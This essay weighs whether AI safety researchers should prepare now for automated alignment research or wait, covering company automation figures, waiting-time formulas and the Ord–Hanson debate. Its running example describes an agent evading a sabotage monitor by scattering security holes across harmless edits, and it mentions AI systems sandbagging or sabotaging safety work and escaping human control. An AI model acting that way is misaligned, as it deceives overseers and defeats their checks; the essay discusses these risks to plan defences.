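# Whether to prepare now for AI that improves itself, or adapt once AI can do safety research

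## The plan to have AI do safety research, and the choice it poses

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as a system designing and developing its own successor without any human intervention, while Fortune (2026) defines it as happening with "little human intervention". The looser definition is more useful for planning, because a company's research can speed up a great deal while people are still in charge of it.

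The companies building these systems also hope to use AI labour to keep the systems safe. A large part of that work is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Safety research is automated once AI systems do most of the work, from choosing experiments to interpreting them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains the appeal with two feedback loops. In one, capable AI speeds up the building of more capable AI, and in the other it speeds up the work of handling such systems safely. If the first loop accelerates rapidly while humans, who are slow and scarce, still do everything in the second, they will probably run out of time.

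So anyone allocating staff or money today has to decide how much to use for preparing the second loop and how much to hold back until the AI systems that would drive it exist.

### One experiment, from idea to result

Suppose a company has AI agents writing software, and a second AI system, the monitor, reads their work and flags anything that looks like sabotage. In an ordinary piece of safety research, a researcher might ask whether the monitor would still catch an agent that hid a security hole by spreading it over twenty harmless-looking edits.

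The research institute Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate), and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses them to classify the work of the company's own agents. In an experiment on how often a model's sabotage is caught, deciding means choosing that question over the fifty others on the team's list. Designing means defining what counts as a security hole and how low a catch rate would be worrying. Building means writing a sealed-off test environment, assembling a few hundred programming tasks and training a model to commit the sabotage on purpose. Running means monitoring the jobs and restarting those that crash.

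Suppose the team then finds that the monitor catches 90% of the holes that an agent inserts in one go and 40% of the scattered ones. The monitor may be weak against a patient saboteur, or half of the scattered holes may never have worked, leaving nothing to catch. Somebody has to find out which before the team writes up the result and decides whether to rebuild the monitor.

Agents already do much of the middle part of this work. In January 2026 the largest category of output from OpenAI's agents was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. In the example, an agent would probably write the test environment and monitor the runs overnight. A person would have come up with the idea, and a person would probably ask whether the scattered holes worked. Fully automated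 safety research would hand those two jobs to AI as well.

An experiment to test whether a new mix of training data raises the model's score in mathematics would have nearly the same six phases, and the same agents can do them with the same skills. It is hard to see how a company could automate the sabotage experiment but not the mathematics one. If anything, the mathematics experiment is easier to automate, since its result is just whether the score rises.

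### From a 2022 proposal to company plans

The plan goes back to March 2022, when Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed "a minimal viable product for alignment" in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He borrowed the term from start-ups, where it means the first version of a product that is good enough to use. He argued that people need only build one AI system that is capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research, and then use it to align the next one, rather than solve alignment for every future system.

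He had two main reasons. First, the field had more ideas than people to pursue them, so such a system would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into alignment progress. Second, judging a proposal is often easier than inventing one, so people could pick out the good ideas from the many that machines produced. He also conceded that a system that speeds up alignment research may be very close to one that speeds up AI progress even more.

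Carlsmith has since given the proposal a clearer defence. He argues that building an aligned AI researcher at the level of the best human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human). So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher, and then they would have its help. Building the researcher first may also work where humans working alone would fail. I think this is an unusually clear comparison of the two technical routes, but it leaves out time. A company could be able to build the researcher and still get it working too late, and Carlsmith counts lack of time among the failures that worry him most.

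OpenAI turned the idea into a programme in July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company would then run on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. Getting the first such researcher right would itself take three kinds of work:

- finding a training signal for tasks that humans struggle to evaluate, partly by having AI systems help with the evaluation;
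- validating the result, by automating the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model;
- testing the whole procedure by training misaligned models on purpose and seeing whether the methods catch them.

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were to lead the team, with 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. They gave themselves four years, until mid-2027. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, covers the plan and the deadline. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, reportedly without delivering much of the promised computing power.

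The plan continued after the team ended. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and gave this as one of its reasons for building one. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include using AI more in their own safety work as it improves. Anthropic already does some of this routinely. Its models are helping to write secure replacements for software that the company used to take from outside suppliers, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

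OpenAI says in the same document that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement and cannot assume safety work will keep pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to build their own successors might raise the risk of people losing control.

### How far automation has got by late 2026

In 2025, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki predicted AI systems that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The March 2028 system would set its own research questions and work with less human supervision.

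OpenAI judged that its forecast had come true on time, based on its own measurements, which it calls preliminary. Some of them are striking. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, whereas before June their total running time had been below that of the humans. Others weaken the claim a little. Of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, though that seems consistent with calling the system an intern.

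Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude, its family of models, "leads". In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, with people still supervising the work. Campbell (2026) reported the 26% figure the same month in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

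On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, reported on an outside review of Anthropic, in which it spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic now improves its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

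This is better evidence than either company's September figures, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. But he also relayed a finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

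Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of capability progress. In August the company did not think its models had reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

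All of these headline figures describe AI research in general or the growth of capabilities, and none separates out safety research. So there is now decent evidence that Carlsmith's first loop is operating, at least at one company, but no comparable figure for the second. The skills overlap so much that agents must be saving safety researchers time too, but that doesn't show how much of the difficult part, the choosing and interpreting, they can do.

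### The window

The plan can only work after AI can do useful safety research and before AI is too capable for people to correct. Many writers call this window "crunch time".

Carlsmith argues that for at least some period before any loss of control, somebody will probably have AI systems that can do alignment research at the level of top human experts. The reasoning is that an AI system able to take control away from people would also be able to do this research. It would probably need to, since a rogue AI that wanted to build a stronger successor would face an alignment problem of its own. But the argument doesn't establish a minimum length for that period, and estimates of it differ widely. The systems might also hold back their best work or sabotage it, or their owners might use them for something else.

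### Four ways to spend a researcher's year

Suppose a safety researcher has the coming year free, and a funder has the money to pay for it. The researcher could spend the year on near-term work, which addresses the safety and harms of AI systems in use today, such as fixing the monitor that watches the company's present agents in the earlier example. Or the researcher could spend it on direct research, in which humans work now on the safety problems of future systems, such as how to monitor an agent much cleverer than its monitor.

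It can also go to preparation, work done now so that automated safety research starts sooner, goes better or gives people more reason to trust it. Our researcher might collect old monitoring experiments, including the ones with broken security holes, and turn them into exercises that test whether an automated researcher draws the right conclusion. Or the funder can save the resources for later, keeping the salary in the bank and spending it on AI labour once there are AI systems worth paying for. Saving pays for adaptation, the policy of leaving the work until those systems exist and people can study and use them.

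A foundation can save by leaving money in an account, but saving is harder inside a company, where resources that one project gives up tend to go to another. When OpenAI tightened security restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power used for reinforcement-learning work on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, and extra work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI was not trying to save computing power, but if a safety team tried to save its computing budget for 2028, other projects would probably use much of it in the same way.

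The categories also overlap. Carlsmith lists a shortage of data among the obstacles to automating alignment research, because the field is young and has few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. A year of direct research adds more of both, so part of it is preparation, whether or not the researcher intended it.

Hardly anyone wants to put everything into one of the four. OpenAI presented Superalignment as an addition to its work on current models. Carlsmith wants people to try extremely hard to automate alignment research, and in the same essay he calls restraint in building more capable AI extremely important. People disagree about where the next person or the next million dollars should go. Anthropic faced a choice of this kind at the end of November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next frontier model by at least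 six weeks and move more than 100 additional employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company still had to decide which problems those employees would work on.

What safety researchers should work on depends a good deal on which future they are in. Anthropic has described three, which The Decoder summarises. In the first, progress stalls. Humans would then keep doing most safety research for years, and direct research would hold its value. In the second, AI makes research far more productive but people still control its direction, and their checking becomes the bottleneck, as human code review already has at Anthropic. The third is full recursive self-improvement, which could leave very little time to prepare once it starts. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and places itself on the second path. A researcher who agrees has reason to spend some of the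 year making AI-made research easier to check, but much less reason to spend the whole year on it.

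## How cheap AI labour changes the value of work done today

The strongest economic reason to wait is that AI may soon do the same work far faster. If an AI system in 2028 can do in two weeks what takes a safety researcher all of 2027, hiring the researcher gets the result sooner but adds only two weeks of AI work to what the field eventually gets done. A funder could reasonably prefer to save the salary and pay for two weeks of AI work in 2028.

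People made this argument about spaceships and computers long before they made it about AI. *You should delay engineering heavy research*, a safety researcher's post from the start of 2025, gives the example of a probe launched to Alpha Centauri in 2025, which would probably arrive after one launched in 2040 because engines would improve in between. *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* applies the same reasoning to work with AI, and its author can think of at least two major projects that should have waited. How long to wait depends on the size of the project and how fast the tools improve.

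### The waiting formula

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out the answer for astronomers in 1999. (The paper took two days to write, according to its first footnote.) The speed of computer that a given sum would buy was doubling every 18 months, so someone with a long calculation might finish sooner by going to the beach first and buying the computer later. In terms of research, the total time to finish is

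T(w) = w + L·2^(−w/d)

where w is the wait before starting, L is how long the project would take at today's speed, and d is the time in which research speed doubles. The first term grows by a month for every month of waiting. The second term shrinks, because the project takes half as long after a wait of d and a quarter as long after a wait of 2d.

Waiting finishes a project sooner only while each extra month of delay shortens the work by more than a month. If the project would take L months at today's speed, and that speed doubles every d months, delay initially shortens the work by L·ln 2/d months per month. So waiting helps only if L exceeds d/ln 2, about 1.44 times the doubling time. For the astronomers' computers this threshold was 26 months, and anyone with a shorter calculation should have started it immediately. For a longer project, the best wait is (d/ln 2)·ln(L·ln 2/d) months,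 after which the remaining work always takes d/ln 2 months.

Suppose a safety project would take 12 months today and research speed doubles every four months, a fast rate chosen only for illustration. At that rate, any project that would take more than 5.8 months today can finish sooner if the researcher waits before starting. The best wait for this project is 4.2 months, by which time research is 2.1 times as fast. The work then takes 5.8 months and ends at month 10, two months sooner than if the researcher had started at once.

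The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR estimates that Anthropic's AI progress has doubled in speed in a year. If safety research did the same, d would be 12 months, the threshold would be 17.3 months, and the researcher should start the 12-month project today. Even at the top of METR's range, a threefold speed-up in a year, the best wait is one month and saves about a day and a half. This is only a rough check, because METR was measuring the pace of AI progress at one company, not the speed of a safety project. It suggests that a four-month doubling time is optimistic for a whole project, though some parts, such as coding, may speed up faster.

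Suppose AI can speed up only half of the 12-month project. The other half might be a trial with human participants, or months of argument over what should count as sabotage. The total becomes w + 6 + 6·2^(−w/4) months, and only the six months that AI can shorten count towards the threshold of 5.8 months. The best wait is now about a week, which shortens the total by about three hours.

The project finishes much sooner if the researcher changes the order of the work. If they start the slow half today and the fast half at month 6, the fast half takes only 2.1 months and the project ends at month 8.1. That is earlier than even the project that AI could speed up in full, because the researcher spends the wait on work that waiting would not have shortened. This only works if the slow half can come first, which it can't if the slow half is interpreting the results of an experiment that hasn't been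 run yet.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula holds the speed of the work constant from the moment it starts. This is right for a space probe or a computer that nobody will replace, but wrong for most software research, because a team can switch to a better model at any time. If the researcher in the example starts now and adopts every improvement when it arrives, the 12-month project ends at month 6.5, and waiting to start would make it end later. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) gives this as a reason to start a groundbreaking project early, in the hope that more capable agents will finish it.

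Waiting is seldom the fastest way to get a result, and the better argument for it is that it saves labour. The same researcher, with the same improving tools, would finish at month 6.5 after 6.5 months of work by starting now, or at month 13.3 after only 1.3 months of work by starting a year from now. Whether saving 5.2 months of work justifies the delay depends on what else the researcher could do with that time and on who needs the result in the meantime.

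The formula also leaves out deadlines. If the tools stay fixed once work begins, the researcher who started at once has done half the project by month 6, while the one who waited has done 31% and does not catch up until just after month 8. If a company has to decide at month 6 whether to rely on a monitor, the half-finished study is more useful. A deadline at month 11 would favour waiting, since only the researcher who waited finishes by then. Uncertainty about the date, rather than the deadline itself, counts against waiting, and nobody knows when the window will open or close.

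The calculation also assumes that the speed-up is steady. *Simulations* (2012) does the same calculation for scientific computing and adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. The trend in the speed of AI-assisted research has a much shorter record than Moore's law had. If the tools stopped improving on the first day of the wait, the researcher would finish at month 16.2, which is 4.2 months later than if they had started immediately, instead of the hoped-for two months earlier. If those were the only two outcomes, waiting would make sense only for someone more than two-thirds sure that the trend would continue.

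Forecasts can also be too conservative. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who had made predictions for 2026 on 14 January said that a month later, those for software engineering already felt much too conservative. If research speed in the example turned out to double every two months, work started after the same 4.2-month wait would finish at month 7.0.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on how much automation speeds up AI research as mixed. It lists several bottlenecks, including ambiguous goals and the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm helped. In a pilot study it cites, forecasters gave only an 18% chance that six years of AI progress would soon fit into two, even in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

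Finally, the formula leaves out what people learn by starting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how firms adopt AI, compares waiting, running a small pilot and deploying fully. If firms expect AI to improve, waiting can become more attractive than deploying fully today, which the paper calls the "AI waiting paradox". But the model also multiplies the quality of future AI by a term that includes what the firm learned from its pilot, so a firm that has learned more gains more from every later improvement. Similarly, a month spent on a rough version of the monitoring experiment might show that half the security holes never work, which would help a researcher design a better full experiment, whenever that begins.

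### Scheduling projects by when AI can do them

*You should delay engineering heavy research* turns the argument into a rule that safety researchers should not start a bigger project without a clear reason to do it now. The author suggests assuming that coding time halves every year, so a project started in two years would need a quarter of the engineering time. At that rate, by the astronomers' formula, only projects that would take more than 17 months today finish sooner if delayed, and hardly any paper-sized project takes that long. So the reason to wait has to be saved effort. The rule suits people who have more ideas than time, which the author thinks describes many safety researchers.

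The author then applied the rule to five papers from 2024 and concluded that half were mistimed, although the comments contain outright criticism of only two. One reported on a prompt injection competition, in which entrants hid instructions in text to make a model disobey its developer. Most of the work had gone into building the platform, and the models used were soon out of date. The other, on checking AI forecasters for consistency, was 56 pages long when 15 might have been enough, and good AI forecasters did not exist yet.

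Of the three well-timed papers, one disclosed a security weakness, one surveyed open problems for other researchers, and one popularised a technique that others soon built on. It is plausible that early work is worthwhile when others can use it soon, though this pattern comes from one person's view of their own work in hindsight. For the same reason, the author would still do work now that shows policymakers what current systems are like or introduces a new research agenda. Both depend on ideas spreading from person to person, which takes time however fast AI agents work.

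How long a project can wait depends less on its size than on how easily its results can be checked. Large software tasks with easily checked results are becoming automatable early. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on such tasks even when they would take a person years. It forecasts 90% reliability only for those that would take a person hours or days. So a researcher could postpone a huge test suite that checks itself, while a small study with a disputed result may need people for much longer.

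A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post from 2025, offers a better way of sorting. People should work now on

- problems they must solve before AI can do research safely and usefully, such as how to oversee it;
- problems that AI will hardly speed up, such as very conceptual questions and policy;
- problems that a few years of human effort could turn from hard to automate into easy to automate.

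The third group is easy to overlook for anyone who schedules projects only by how soon AI could do them, because the part that takes thought looks small. In the monitoring example, agents could run thousands of tests for scattered security holes if they had an exact definition of a hole that works. Writing that definition may take a person months of thought, and it adds little until the agents are good enough to use it.

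Delay has its own dangers. One reader of the post on engineering-heavy research took it as an argument for saving effort for a final sprint on safety, just before AI becomes too strong to control, and worried that people might misjudge the timing and start too late. Another noticed that in the starship story, the one job worth doing before the best launch date is building better engines. In AI, that could mean making AI more capable as fast as possible, which a safety researcher is unlikely to want. The waiting formula cannot resolve these concerns, because it takes the growth in speed as given and has no term for how faster AI affects the risk.

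### Whether human insight adds to AI labour or multiplies it

The forum post contrasts two simple models of research with AI. In the additive model, solving alignment takes some amount of research, humans do part of it, AI does more, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative model, people come to supervise AIs as they would graduate students, and the value of the AIs' work depends on how well people direct and judge it.

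Suppose AI systems will do 100 researcher-years of alignment work during the window. On the additive view, a researcher who works through the coming year raises the total to 101, so the year looks almost worthless. On the multiplicative view, AI work counts only if people can direct and judge it well enough to use it. If they can do that for 20% of the work, 20 researcher-years count. If the coming year's research raised that share to 23%, it would add three more. The post makes the larger claim that research experience built today is worth ten times as much at crunch time, but it does not derive the figure.

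The multiplicative view favours only some early work. On either view, a result that agents could reproduce in an afternoon adds little unless someone learned about the problem by getting it. Another reader asked whether current safety research is therefore more valuable for training researchers than for the knowledge it produces, and the reply was that both matter.

A critic in the comments argued that expert supervisors won't be the bottleneck for very long. The critic expected a harder limit, that a company can't safely deploy its strongest models at all, and so recommended work on methods of overseeing AI, which would help with every research problem at once. Someone replied that nobody could tell whether such methods worked, because nobody can yet measure the chance of catastrophe from a given deployment. The critic answered that a safety team could at least compare how worried it was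 by two deployment plans. Even if the critic is right, this doesn't bring back the additive view. Early work would still multiply what later AI labour achieves, but by providing ways to check AI work rather than knowledge of a subject.

Some evidence supports a multiplier of either sort. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. Africa expects AI to remain unable to replace human judgement there for at least 18 months from March 2026, and concludes that experienced researchers become more valuable as experiments get cheaper to run. OpenAI's figures fit this so far, since its agents still do very little high-level planning. A commenter on the 2025 post similarly reports, as a user, that language models help mainly with questions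 the commenter can almost answer already, because only then is a wrong answer easy to spot.

How long the multiplier lasts matters as much as its size. If the system that OpenAI plans for March 2028 chooses its research questions well, a person's insight from 2027 can guide AI work for about a year. If the system produces research faster than people can judge it, good human judgement becomes scarcer and more valuable.

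### Ord's reasons for acting early

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the general question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* in 2014, before AI labour was part of it. Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done early could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. The early research might address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach, others might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easier. He attributes all of this to nearsightedness, his term for the value lost when people work on a threat too distant to see clearly.

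The figure of a tenth was a guess, but later tools alone could now reduce the value of today's work that much, even for somebody who had picked the right risk and the right approach. If the labour a project needs halves every year, it falls to a tenth in three years and four months. If it halves every four months, that takes 13 months. The discount applies only if AI can speed up all of the work and nobody needs the result sooner.

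Ord's dates came from a survey of 174 experts. Their median year for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among the leading AI researchers it was 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. In *Broad timelines*, from March 2026, his own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. By transformative AI he loosely means AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and has already doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress. The survey asked a slightly different question, but his date is close to the survey's, and the time left has more than halved. One reply to the essay gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within five years. With so much less time left, a good deal of research that Ord would have called "early" in 2014 is no longer early.

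He gave four reasons for acting early. One is course setting, which means finding out that an effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. This saves more the sooner it happens. A current example is Africa's advice that the field should stop funding capacity to carry out experiments. If that advice is right, each engineer a safety group hires this year for routine experiments adds a small mistake that gets harder to undo. Cheap AI labour makes course setting more important, because far more work will follow whatever course people set.

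Self-improvement means lasting gains in skill or organisation, such as those from a degree, and people who make them earlier have more years to use them. This advantage shrinks as transformative AI gets closer, but less than one might expect. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have its effect and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. This estimate only accounts for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. A skill can lose its value much sooner if AI learns to do the same job.

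Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Ord notes that money in the bank might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, whereas an hour spent early on building a movement could bring in a hundred hours later, until the movement runs out of people who are easy to reach. Research can also contribute to growth. A reader pointed out in 2014 that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, whereas talking about it attracts those who like to talk.

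In January 2026, Toby Tremlett of the Effective Altruism Forum promoted *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* to the Forum's readers again. He asked whether the movement had used the intervening years well, and polled them on whether it should have put more into community growth at the expense of research. One commenter said that the movement still has less talent and power than big problems demand. Another recommended learning from the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose careers that do good. A third said that their answer rested largely on thinking that people who expect AI soon have too much influence. These replies are weak evidence either way, and none of the three commenters tried to estimate the value of the research given up. Whether to favour growth in the coming years also depends on what the recruits would do. Growth would help little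 if they would write code that agents will soon write, but people who can direct and judge AI work could be very valuable.

Of the four reasons to start early, Ord was least sure of serial depth, the number of steps that people must take one after another. He compared it to building a skyscraper, where each storey must be in place before builders can start the next. Examples from business suggested that serial depth called for a head start of a couple of years at most, which was no reason to hurry with 25 to 35 years left. It may now be the best of the four reasons for somebody who expects the window to open within two or three years. AI labour also helps less with serial depth than with most things. A thousand agents can run a thousand versions of a monitoring experiment at once, but they can't design the fourth round before they have seen the results of the third. Faster agents will shorten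 each round, but not the time spent waiting for a training run or for people to agree. Research that consists mostly of such waiting is like the slow half of the 12-month project, so a researcher who plans to do it should start it first.

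## Whether the future is too uncertain to plan for

Starting slow work early only helps if the work turns out to be useful. A team could spend 2027 building a monitor that reads agents' written reasoning, and find in 2029 that the most capable agents no longer reason in words. People who would rather wait think most preparation carries this risk, because nobody can yet see the systems it is for. Their argument has five steps:

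1. Nobody knows how the most dangerous AI systems will work, so nobody can tell which safety problems they will have or which tools will help.
2. Useful safety work usually starts from a concrete design.
3. Problems will show up in weaker systems first, while people still have time to respond.
4. Resources saved now will buy more later, when people will also know more.
5. So people should save most of their resources and spend them once the problems appear.

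Ord's point about nearsightedness, that early work may be aimed at the wrong problem, supports the first step of the argument. He notes that money, influence and supporters lose less value when this happens, because people can redirect them. He would still do some specialist research early, to learn whether a risk is credible or to give a field enough academic standing to attract others.

### Hanson's case for waiting

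Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has defended the whole argument for years. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he assumes that AI will spread as earlier technologies did. Many competing suppliers sell systems of similar ability, the systems improve gradually, and people deal with most problems as they appear. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran an army could do much more damage by disobeying, but so could a general, and Hanson doesn't see why the AI should worry outsiders more. He argues that controlling a system has usually depended on knowing in detail how it does its job, so he would invest the money now and pay for the analysis later.

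Three years earlier, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson compared early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He said building a research field makes sense only when the time it takes roughly matches the time left before anyone needs it, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He also worried that if people raised the alarm too early, the public would learn to ignore it, even once the problem was acute.

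Hanson accepts that one scenario would justify early work, a sudden local takeoff, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called "foom". In this scenario, a single AI system goes very quickly from unremarkable to more powerful than the rest of the world combined. There would be little warning and no chance to correct mistakes, so any safety work would have to be done beforehand. But Hanson thinks people overestimate how likely this is.

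The disagreement is largely about how "lumpy" progress is. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is 0.5% each year and about 5% over the next decade, which might well justify some work today. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, the time needed might vary by 10% either way, and the chance over the next decade is practically zero. Hanson thinks innovation comes mostly from small improvements. His evidence includes the fairly smooth improvement of locomotives since about 1800 and the fairly small share of citations that go to the few most-cited research papers. The citations are weak evidence because they measure how often researchers use an idea, not how much it improved a machine.

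### Total resources or elapsed time

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, drafted a reply to Hanson in 2017 and posted it later as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. He gave four reasons for urgency that don't require a local takeoff:

- Property rights may not protect people from AIs that are far more capable than they are.
- Aligned AI may cost more to design and run, so if unaligned systems come first, aligned ones may never catch up.
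- AIs' control of the economy may grow slowly by their standards but quickly by human ones.
- By the time human-level AI has made it obvious that alignment is hard, superintelligent AI that can manipulate people's beliefs may be close.

Dai's point about property rights challenges Hanson's trust in ordinary institutions, while the others challenge his trust in warning signs, because even a clear sign can come too late.

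Hanson answered in the comments that "solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". If so, people can wait for a warning and then put enormous effort into the problem. Others disagreed. One pointed out that scientific fields with a thousand times the resources had not progressed a thousand times as fast. Another compared alignment to general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have invented it as easily as one Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have invented it fifty times as fast.

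The same discussion illustrates the difference with a software developer's rule of thumb that output is roughly time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. With base-10 logarithms, ten programmers produce 10 units of work in ten years, while a thousand programmers produce only 3 units in one year, despite putting in ten times as much labour. But the discussion also includes an exception for problems that need only one breakthrough, which any small team might make. If each team has a 1% chance of success per year, a hundred teams have a 63% chance of at least one success in a year. A single team would need a hundred years for the same chance, so Hanson is right about problems like this.

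AI labour would be an extreme case of what Hanson recommends, a huge amount of effort in a short time. It should work well for finding a flaw in a proposed safeguard, where only one of thousands of attacks has to succeed, but much less well for work with many steps that each depend on the one before. How much work to leave until later therefore depends on which problems remain, and a funder can't decide this by estimating the total labour available.

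Dai then asked which warning sign would leave enough time. He thought it reasonable to judge that such a sign had already appeared. Hanson replied that human-level AI wasn't remotely close and that a few people should track the problem in case this changed. He wouldn't simply trust researchers who called for more money for their own field. Dai admitted that he knew of no really good argument for human-level AI within a few decades. He felt urgency because some philosophical problems might take a century to solve, so it would be hopeless to start only when there was a clear ten-year warning. Hanson doubted that solving them would help much, and expected studying concrete systems, once they existed, to help more.

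Dai also made a practical objection to saving. A funder can save money for later, but a researcher who does no alignment work this year doesn't give the field an extra researcher in the future. If a clear warning brought in a lot of new funding, the saved money would add little, because the field would still be short of qualified people. That shortage matters less when AI agents do much of the research, since money can then buy more of it. But money saved until everybody is worried will still be a small share of the total funding.

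### Which premises have weakened

Hanson's claim that AI is far off has held up worst. According to *Broad timelines*, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the time until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI and a well-known proponent of long timelines, gives 2045 as his median forecast for the full automation of remote work. In the exchange with Dai, Hanson offered to bet against a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty, and called those predictions "crazy extreme". Neither date has arrived, so he may still be right. But Ord's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038 now counts as fairly cautious, though it concerns a somewhat different event.

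Forecasts can all be wrong together, and Hanson has argued that people are overconfident about distant, abstract events. But his own rule for building fields, which compares how long a field takes to build with how soon it will be needed, no longer supports waiting. Ord recalls that Allan Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance about ten years ago, and that it now has hundreds of practitioners. If a field takes ten years to build and there are even odds that people will need it within twelve, the two timescales match closely enough to satisfy Hanson's rule.

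Hanson's claim about unknown designs has weakened less. Researchers can now study agents that already do much of the routine work of AI research, a far more concrete subject than anyone had in 2014. If the first dangerous systems are descendants of these agents, some of the detail Hanson wanted is already available if they arrive by 2028, but it may not be if they arrive in 2035. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before his essay, and the next nine years could bring as much change.

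Monitoring AI's written reasoning illustrates both sides of this. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord called readable reasoning an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage. Somebody planning for AI safety in 2014 could hardly have relied on it, which supports Hanson's view. But developers could lose it, and Ord thinks research that makes AI reasoning unreadable in exchange for a meaningful gain in capability could be among the most harmful ever done.

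It is still unclear whether warnings will come in time. Ord expects that if progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the danger visible, perhaps enough for the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence. He also thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He thinks it unlikely that it has already happened in secret, but he can't rule that out either. Hanson's reason for preferring to save also still applies, and cheap AI labour strengthens it for any work that agents will soon do well.

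Together, these changes narrow the case for waiting. It no longer applies to studying AI or training people to oversee it, but it may well apply to developing detailed solutions for systems nobody has built.

### Experiments on systems that are not yet dangerous

Much current safety research uses experiments on present systems as weak proxies for future ones. For example, the monitoring experiment's 40% catch rate for scattered security holes comes from one monitor and one agent that researchers trained to misbehave. The rate might be very different for a much smarter agent with its own reasons for sabotage.

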